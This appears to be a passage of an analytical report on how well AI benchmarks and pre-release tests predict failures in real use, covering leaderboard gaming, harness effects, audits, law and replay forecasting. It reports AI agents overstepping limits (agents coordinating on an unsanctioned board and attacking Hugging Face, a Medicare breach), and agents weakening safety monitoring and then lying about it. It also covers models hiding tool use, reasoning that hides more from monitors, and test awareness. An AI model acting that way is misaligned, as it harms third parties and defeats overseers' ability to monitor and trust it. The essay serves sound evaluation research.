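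Arena correctly replied that the two identical copies' scores did not really differ, because their margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. But a company that can publish the better of two scores benefits from this noise. With margins that wide, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

The two sides disagreed more sharply about a simulation. Singh and colleagues reported in one passage that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing twenty raised it by about 50. These results can't both be true of the same group of variants. Arena objected that the result depended on how widely the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen. For ten variants to produce a 100-point gain, their scores would need a standard deviation of about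 65 points, roughly six times the noise in the Cohere experiment. Arena estimated that 50 tests and 3,000 votes would produce a gain of about 11 points, which would shrink as new votes came in.

Luck alone probably adds 10 to 20 points to a model's score, enough to move it up several places on a leaderboard where scores are close. But a 20-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of contests against the lower-scored model.

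Larger gains would have to come from real differences between variants. Arena considers this a benefit of private testing, because it helps companies find the model that people like best. That argument depends on the company then releasing the model, since a score for a model customers can't use is a worse guide to performance in the field than a score inflated by luck for a model they can use. In April 2025, Meta's entry on the leaderboard was a special version of Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to update its policies.

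Private testing also gives companies more of the visitors' requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data helped little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live votes.

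Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and Arena was defending its own product. They agree that choosing the best of several scores inflates the reported score, and disagree mainly about how much.

In its reply, Arena said it planned to state explicitly that any company may test several variants. If more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would also mark a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, under which Arena would publish every private score and allow perhaps three variants at a time. A threshold of ten is generous, because the best of ten identical variants gets about three-quarters of the lucky gain that the best of 27 gets. New votes also remove the lucky gain only gradually if the old votes still count, so 60% of it would remain after 3,000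 old votes and 2,000 new ones.

Arena publishes a log of changes to its scoring, so outsiders can tell when a score has moved because the counting changed. In October 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* explained that the rules for counting agents' failed commands had wrongly flagged some correct tests and empty searches, and had missed some real errors. An AI judge now decides which commands count as failed.

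### One model, two scores

A developer can also raise a score by changing the harness, the software around the model that determines what it remembers and which tools it has. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, scores models by how few actions they need compared with people, so the scores don't measure reliability.

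| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and the second from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The third is ARC Prize's result from November 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

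In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each set-up. In the adapted set-up, its scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the best was less than 2 points above the average of the six. In the standard set-up, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

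OpenAI reported the 99.9% on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra and said the model "saturates" the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. ARC Prize had published both figures on the day of the launch, but one of its summary tables lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, without stating the set-up for either. That looks like a gain of 92 points in two months, but in the standard set-up the gain was about 55 points, which is still very large.

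The set-up can also change which model scores highest. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's summary table, Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%, presumably with an adapted set-up, and GPT-6.2 leads with 100%.

The adapted set-up is arguably the better guide to how the model performs in use. OpenAI points out that its own products, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, already keep the model's reasoning and summarise long conversations. The standard software discarded the reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again on every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising conversations are also general settings, not ones designed for these games.

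OpenAI benefits from this argument, but ARC Prize accepts that the two set-ups measure different things. The standard one compares models under equal conditions, and the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The adapted score is more relevant to a company that uses Codex. A company that connects the model to its own software without those settings may get results nearer the standard score. Neither score is much of a guide to performance in office work, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

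OpenAI examined the standard software because a low score had puzzled it. Developers probably search harder for faults in a test when the result disappoints them, and if so, they will correct more of the errors that lower their scores than of those that raise them. However, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, partly because some of the benchmark's tests accepted incomplete work, which raises scores.

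### What developers gain and what restrains them

High scores help sell models. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra opens by calling it the world's most intelligent and aligned model, then lists benchmark results. Esposito and Zhang (2026) note in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that such scores appear in companies' press releases and in regulatory filings.

Benchmarks may also be weaker than everyone would like. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a private benchmark maker pays the full cost of improving a test but receives only part of the benefit, because buyers, regulators and rival companies also use the results. If the maker receives a quarter of the benefit, it will stop spending when another dollar would still produce four dollars of total benefit. This follows from the model's assumptions, which don't establish how large the maker's share really is.

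*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that competition also pushes companies to release models before evaluating them carefully. This is plausible, but the paper offers it as a premise and doesn't measure it.

On tests of dangerous abilities, however, a developer gains from a low score. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. If a model does well on a test of, say, knowledge of biological weapons, its developer may have to add safeguards or delay the release. A weak test set-up would help to produce a low score. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a tester who gave GPT-6 Astra only the standard software would have underestimated it by 37 points.

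Companies sometimes act on unwelcome results. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Customers restrain developers too, because they can try a model on their own tasks and switch to a competitor. The risk of embarrassment also restrains them, as Meta found in 2025. Lawsuits are a newer restraint. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. But that case concerns dangerous conduct, and a developer has less to fear from a court if its agent merely fails more often than its benchmark score implies.

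Private testing, adapted set-ups and the use of scores in marketing are well documented. The claim that companies do these things to mislead people is an inference, and often isn't needed to explain them. A team with ten variants has to choose one, and picking the one with the highest score is a natural way to do it. As with armies that tested their own bomblets, a company's stake in the result is a reason to check it but doesn't prove dishonesty.

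### What outside testers can see

An outside check is limited by the tester's access to the system. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. A company's own staff can examine everything, including the training data. Trusted outside auditors usually see some documents and test the model under agreed conditions, while independent researchers can only send it requests and read the answers. Ordinary users see failures that none of the others thought to look for, but cannot count them.

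Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that outsiders examine both what a system does and how an organisation built and deployed it. They borrow the distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's records and assurance also covers the processes behind them. They tried their method on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. The results were encouraging, but they don't show that systems examined this way fail less often in use.

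For Kim and colleagues, a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. This is a weaker requirement than independence, because a consultant hired by the developer would meet it but might still hope for more work from the same client.

METR avoids some of this conflict. It says AI companies don't pay for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. But it still needs their permission to test a model before release. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had access to the model for four weeks before release, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. That was enough time to run many tasks that take hours, but not to follow an agent through months of work.

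Apollo also had little time to test GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on developers for income, but it too has relied on agreements with them for early access.

After an incident, an outside investigator may see much more than anyone could learn by sending requests to the released model. In August 2026, for example, METR published a brief investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

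These evaluators mostly ask whether a model could do serious harm or escape control, because governments and donors fund them to find this out. METR's comparison of automated tests with maintainers' judgments is an exception. A hospital or bank that wants to know how often an agent will make mistakes can expect little help from most pre-release checks.

### What the law requires

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices. The main examples are the EU and California.

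The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with tests designed to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, companies that sign should also bring in independent evaluators, unless a new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

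California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must say how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to use any. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

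Both laws concern severe harm. An agent that botched one hotel booking in ten would trigger neither reporting duty, however many customers it served.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice.

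The government has no product to sell, so it could be a more independent tester than the developer. But The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Buyers can't use test results they never see, and outsiders can't judge whether the testing was any good.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further and proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Permanent evaluators could solve much of the access problem, because they could see every test a company had run, including those it chose not to publish.

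David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford compliance costs that might put a small competitor out of business, but it is a better argument for exempting small developers than for letting the largest ones test themselves. Other campaigners want much more than Amodei, who opposes a general pause. In the same month, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued Anthropic and four other companies to stop them from developing more advanced models.

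### Nineteen incidents out of how many?

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. Other developers can learn from these reports, which describe events in real use, or close to it, that no benchmark had predicted.

The count can't be turned into a failure rate because the number of tasks the agents carried out isn't given. Nineteen cases would be about one in 5,000 if the agents had done 100,000 tasks, but about one in five million if they had done 100 million. Clearance teams had the same problem when they could count duds but did not know how many bomblets had landed.

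People outside OpenAI also don't know how many cases it missed or left out. When OpenAI reran 54,218 past coding tasks, it flagged 34 serious violations by GPT-6 Astra, or about six in every 10,000 tasks if it ran each task once. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce more than 600. This suggests that more went wrong than the 19 cases OpenAI noticed and judged worth publishing. It doesn't mean that OpenAI is hiding hundreds of incidents, because the rerun may have used a much lower threshold than the public reports.

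The cluster of incidents in May and June doesn't show that agents behaved worse in those months. OpenAI may have searched its records from that period more thoroughly after the attack on Hugging Face in July, and later cases may have taken time to investigate. A company that looks harder will find more incidents, so a rising count can reflect better monitoring. A rule that punished companies for high counts would encourage them to look less.

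Another problem is that governments can learn of failures late. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

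Legal definitions leave developers room to judge what to report. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the episode demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. The developer decides first whether such a case meets the definition, and usually only the developer has the records.

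Outsiders can calculate a crash rate for Waymo's driverless cars by dividing the reported crashes by the miles driven. An AI developer presumably has similar usage totals for its agents, because it bills customers for their use. If OpenAI published the number of agent tasks each month alongside its incidents, outsiders could at least calculate how many incidents it reports per task.

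## How can reliability in use be estimated before release?

The best-documented way to forecast how often a new AI system will fail is to run it on real past requests and count the failures. In tests of this method on ChatGPT conversations, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but one was off by a factor of 21. Silent trials, tests by ordinary users and a small first release can catch problems that such a forecast misses. With any method, supporting a claim about rare failures requires a large number of uses.

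### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a share p of uses and a tester runs it n times. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees none can reject, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so np is close to ln 20, or about 3, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. King and colleagues list how many bomblets a tester needs to test to show that the dud rate is below a given limit, including when a few fail.

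| Limit | No duds | One dud | Two duds | Three duds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 1,580 | 2,097 | 2,583 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

These numbers hold only if the tester fixes the sample size in advance. King and colleagues suggest that a tester who finds duds can move to the next size in the row, but each extension gives a bad bomblet another chance to pass. If the true dud rate is exactly 1% and the tester is willing to test up to 773 bomblets, the chance of passing rises from 5% to about 11%.

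The same arithmetic applies to AI. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003%. Most tests are far smaller. An agent that completes 1,000 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,000 runs are too few to establish that.

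Near-identical test cases provide less information than independent ones. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 100 requests, each reworded ten times, with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes in each group of ten. The formula for bomblets from the same shell then gives a divisor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the test provides about as much information as 182 independent runs. The upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%, or 16,000 failures in a million uses. If all ten versions of a request always succeed or fail together, the limit is 3%.

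A larger sample also doesn't correct for unrealistic conditions. Firing ten times as many M85s onto the same Norwegian gravel might have narrowed the 95% interval to between 1.04% and 1.18%, but about 10% would still have failed at the Lebanese sites.

### Reweighting test results

A tester with separate results for each kind of situation can recalculate overall reliability for the mix expected in the field. This takes almost no extra work, but it can make the estimate much less precise.

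The system in the earlier example succeeds in 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones. If the test had 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, the measured success rate would be 97.1%, with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. Reweighting to an even mix gives 89.5%, but the margin grows to about 4 points because the 100 hard cases now determine half of the result. The tester would do better to run more hard cases from the start.

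If 5% of real uses are of a kind that nobody tested, reweighting the test results to match real use still leaves overall reliability uncertain by 5 percentage points, no matter how many other cases the tester runs.

A company that is replacing an older system can take the expected mix from that system's records. Without such records, it has to ask the people who do the work. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much their duties depended on each of the same set of mental abilities, such as memory and planning. They also had a language model grade benchmark questions by how much of each ability they demand, and used the results to profile six AI systems. Combining the survey with the profiles shows which systems are strongest in the abilities that matter most for a job.

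The result is a relative score, not a failure rate. The weights describe how important an ability is, not how often a task needs it, and a system with a good score may still not be good enough for the job. Prunty and colleagues checked their method on simulated agents and did not compare the scores with performance at work. They recommend using it to choose what to pilot, not as a substitute for the pilot.

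### Replaying real requests

A company with existing users can sample their requests directly instead of sorting requests into kinds and guessing how often each occurs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks these replies for misconduct and banned content, and the share it flags is the forecast rate after release. Once the new model is released, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

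OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applied simulated deployment to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 15 cases per 100,000 replies, the actual rate might be 10 or 22.

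Replay was most accurate for large changes. When the real rate of a behaviour had changed by at least half, replay correctly forecast the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses requests that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of 13, little better than chance.

Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared replay with the assumption that each behaviour would be as common as with the previous model.

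| Behaviours | Replay was closer | The old rate was closer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 | 3 |
| Rate changed by less | 3 | 6 |
| All | 11 | 9 |

Overall, replay was no better than assuming no change. It can still be worth doing, because a company mainly needs warning of behaviours that are about to become much more common. But the company doesn't know in advance which behaviours those are, and replay sometimes forecasts a change that doesn't happen.

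The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service. They found that changes in what users asked accounted for at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category.

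That is encouraging, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. However, the successive models in this study were similar, and a new product that attracts different users could change the mix of requests far more.

Williams and colleagues fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release. The forecasts for the other models were retrospective.

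### Later checks of the forecasts

OpenAI has used replay for later models, but it has published little about whether those forecasts came true. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and its estimates sometimes significantly biased. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI tested the simulation by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and comparing the results with the replies users had received. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for misconduct.

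That check measures how faithful the simulation is, but it doesn't test a forecast about a new model. OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release, because it had since changed the method. It said it would make such comparisons a priority. A developer that wants to learn from its forecasts should keep the old method running until it has the results from after release, even if it has built a better one.

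### The limits of replay

Replay is harder for agents because their tools act on the outside world, so a new model rerunning an old task could delete real files or send real emails. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only versions of online services. When it had these resources, a judge shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them.

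*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how engineers at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, run customer-service agents through 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. Any tool that would change a customer's records is replaced with made-up responses. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration before customers encountered them. However, even a convincing made-up response can be wrong about what the real tool would have done. The simulations also can't reveal delays, faults in the bank's own systems or the effects of one action on later ones, so Nubank follows them with a live evaluation.

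People outside a company usually can't see its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues instead replayed 100,000 public chats that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is surprisingly accurate for chats up to three years old, but the chats contain few examples of agents at work. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misconduct most closely tied to agents.

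The private sample has gaps too, because it left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The forecasts concern conduct, and nobody has shown that they work equally well for ordinary mistakes. To forecast how often a model gives a wrong answer, a company would need a grader that can recognise wrong answers, which is often harder than recognising banned content.

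Replay also samples too few conversations to measure rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem risky, then reweighting the results to match the real mix. That would help only if the dangerous situations already occur in past conversations.

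### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the new system receives live inputs at the site where it will be used, but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. Testers record the outputs and later compare them with what happened. Unlike replay, this tests the system on current cases, along with any missing data and software faults at the site.

A hospital could test a sepsis alarm this way. About 6.6% of the hospitalisations in the Michigan study involved sepsis, so a similar hospital with 3,000 admissions a month would see about 200 cases. If the alarm caught a third of them, the margin of error on that share would be about 6.5 percentage points. The hospital could so find out within one month, before any doctor relied on the alarm, that it misses most cases. The hospital could also count how many of the flagged patients doctors were already treating.

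An alarm that nobody sees also can't influence doctors, as the live alarm may have done in the study of Epic's revised model.

For the same reason, a silent trial can't show what people will do with the system's advice. A silent version of the Oxford trial would have measured only the chatbots' own performance, not how well people did with their help. Silent trials also work poorly for agents. If an agent decides to refund a customer and nobody carries out the refund, the rest of the task never happens. Testers can judge the agent's first decision, but after that they need simulated responses again.

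### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives the system to a small group, watches for failures, and lets more people use it only if the results are good enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a few of the company's employees used a new model that could work alone for very long periods. The model was more persistent than earlier ones and sometimes worked around restrictions that had stopped them. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior.

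OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the missed cases minor.

This is a good example of limited use exposing problems that tests had missed, and of a company acting on them, but it is weaker evidence that the repaired system was reliable. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but nobody can apply the 3/n rule without the number of sessions. An AI company's employees may also use a model very differently from its customers.

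Any first stage is somewhat unrepresentative because early users tend to be more skilled and more forgiving than later ones, and may avoid giving an unfamiliar system their most important work. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing the first group at random from the people who will eventually use the system.

Staged release does make the public part of the test, but it exposes far fewer people to unknown faults than releasing the system to everyone at once. Suppose a system has an undiscovered fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses. A first stage of 3,000 uses has a 95% chance of revealing it, with three failures on average. If the system goes straight to a million uses, the fault causes about 1,000 failures, or fewer if the developer notices it along the way and prevents some of them.

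The smaller total doesn't make it fair to impose the risk on the first group. They should know that they are using a system on trial, be free to refuse, and have another way to get the same thing done. Bystanders, such as a pedestrian near a driverless car or a company whose server an agent attacks, can't make that choice. When a single failure could kill many people or do other irreversible harm, even a small first stage may be too dangerous, and the developer has to rely on simulation or not release the system. For a customer-service agent whose mistakes someone can put right, the objection supports requiring consent and compensation but is a weak reason to avoid a staged release.

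### A margin based on earlier gaps

Developers can also adjust a test result by the gap between test and field failure rates in earlier systems. If previous products failed three times as often in the field as in tests, a developer might multiply the new product's test failure rate by three.

Test results can be adjusted to estimate reliability in use by subtracting points from the success rate or by multiplying the failure rate, and the two methods can give different estimates. METR found that the success rate of AI code changes was about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged them than when automatic tests did. For an agent that passes 80% of the tests, subtracting 24 points gives 56%, which multiplies its failure rate by 2.2, from 20% to 44%. For an agent that passes 95%, subtracting 24 points gives 71%, while multiplying its failure rate by 2.2 gives a success rate of 89%.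 METR's data can't show which method is right for a much better agent.

A margin based on only a few earlier products is also unreliable. If a new product is no different in kind from the k products before it, the chance that it will have the largest gap so far between measured and field reliability is 1/(k + 1). A developer who uses the largest of three earlier gaps as the margin therefore has a 25% chance of exceeding it. Reducing that chance to 5% would require 19 earlier products.

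Published gaps between tested and field reliability are also a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to investigate a product that seems to be failing. The M85's factor of five to ten would have been far too large a margin for Epic's revised sepsis model, which did about as well in the field as in Epic's tests.

OpenAI makes a more specific correction by replaying the same conversations with the old and new models and comparing the two simulations with each other. Any error that affects both simulations equally cancels out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that banned sexual content would become about 40% more common than with GPT-5.5, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. Multiplying the old model's rate in real use by 1.4 would give a forecast for the new one. This method should work well if the two models are similar, but a simulation may not show a behaviour that only the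 new model has.

### Tests by ordinary users

The American military runs two kinds of test on weapons. In developmental tests, the maker and the officials running the programme look for faults and check the weapon against its specification. In operational tests, ordinary troops use it in conditions meant to resemble combat. A weapon that does well when the maker's engineers handle it can still do badly when a tired crew has to maintain it in the mud.

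By law, a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the operational tests and reports on them to Congress. It doesn't build or buy the weapons, so it gains nothing from a good result. Kenneth Israel's task force recommended more realistic munitions tests and wanted this office involved in them.

A list of failure rates for dozens of weapons in both kinds of test would also help buyers set margins. They could see how often the rate rises when ordinary troops take over, and by how much.

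In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E says it wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. It plans to use data from contractors' own tests and from early use by troops, and to get involved while a weapon is still in development, when faults are cheaper to fix.

Testers who are involved early may find serious faults while there is still money for a redesign, and sharing results avoids paying for similar tests three times. But the maker chooses the conditions for its own tests, so a test office that relies more on those results has less chance of noticing what they leave out. The Pentagon's operational test office also has fewer people to look for such gaps, because in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size.

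DOT&E also relies on simulation, because live tests can't cover every kind of combat, and it wants testers to compare the simulation's predictions with physical tests. OpenAI makes the same check when it compares a replay with real conversations. Both simulations can cover situations that would be too expensive or dangerous to test directly, but a good match in the situations testers can check doesn't guarantee a good match in the ones they can't.

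In an operational test of an AI agent, the staff who will use the agent would try it with their own tools and records, without help from the developer's engineers. Someone with no stake in the sale would choose the tasks and judge the results. Outside AI evaluators seldom run such tests, but a large buyer such as a hospital group could run one itself and make the purchase depend on the result.

### Counting uses as well as failures

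Developers can improve all of these estimates by comparing earlier estimates with what happened in the field, which requires a record of both failures and uses. For the M85, there was no count of duds in Iraq or of bomblets used in Lebanon.

The munitions database that Kenneth Israel's task force proposed would have recorded how many munitions an army fired and where. Surveyors search only some of the places where munitions land, so a team that has found 19 duds on one hillside can do little with an army's total for the whole war. The database might have shown whether three or four shells opened over site 804 in Lebanon. The task force also suggested putting radio tags on the containers of existing cluster munitions to help people find where they had landed.

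A company whose driverless cars cover more miles than a competitor's will report more crashes even if the cars are equally safe. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* adds that several companies may report the same crash, and that some have better access to information about their cars than others. Dividing crashes by miles removes only part of the problem, because a mile on a quiet suburban road carries less risk than a mile in a busy city centre.

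Estimating the rate of a rare harm takes a very large number of uses. If human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, the 3/n rule means that a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its self-driving cars do no worse.

For AI agents, failures are harder to count than uses, because users don't report them all and may not notice some. A company can estimate the unreported failures by checking a random sample of tasks. For example, suppose customers complain about 50 of 100,000 tasks, but reviewers find 20 failures in a random sample of 1,000. The estimated failure rate is 0.05% based on complaints but 2% based on the sample, which is 40 times higher.

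### From a test result to a range

For example, OpenAI replayed its own employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and 34 serious violations were flagged in 54,218 tasks, or 6.3 per 10,000. The table gives the range estimated from this rate for real use by similar employees, also per 10,000 tasks.

| Source of uncertainty | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.3 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Violations the monitor missed | 4.4 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
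| Awareness of being tested | 4.4 | 7.5 | 14.0 |
| Errors in the simulation | 0.9 | 7.5 | 70 |

Each row builds on the one above it and rests on an assumption:

- The first row is a 95% interval. It assumes that the tasks were independent and that every flag was correct. Many tasks probably involved the same code, which would widen the interval, and false alarms would lower all three figures.
- For the second row, OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the monitor on violations that people had already identified. It caught 97.6% of the clear ones and 69% of the borderline ones. The low figure assumes that all the violations were clear, the high figure that all were borderline, and the middle figure that half were. The monitor reads the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, so it may have missed more.
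- Astra voiced awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks. The high figure in the third row assumes that it behaved perfectly in all of those and would not have done so in real use. The other two assume that awareness made no difference.
- The last row allows for an error of five times in either direction, because Williams and colleagues found that most replay forecasts were within a factor of two to five. They measured this on chats, so it may be too small for coding tasks, and even on chats one forecast was off by a factor of 21.

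The range is about 90 to 7,000 violations per million tasks. It is probably too wide in one respect, since the low assumptions are unlikely to all be true at once, and so are the high ones. Nearly all the width comes from the simulation, so replaying ten times as many tasks would hardly narrow it. Comparing replays with real coding sessions would narrow it much more.

The range covers only the most serious flags. The monitor also flagged lesser problems, such as overstating what the model had achieved, in 13.62% of tasks. The range applies to OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI warns that the replay doesn't directly measure how the model behaves with customers, who have different tasks and safeguards. Nobody has published a ratio between the two groups' rates.

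A small first release to customers could supply that missing figure. If people carefully reviewed the first 5,000 tasks, they would expect to find about four serious violations at the middle estimate. If they found none, the upper limit for those customers would be 6 per 10,000. If they found 20, the rate would be about 40 per 10,000, with a 95% interval of 24 to 62, and the company would have good reason to stop before the next stage.
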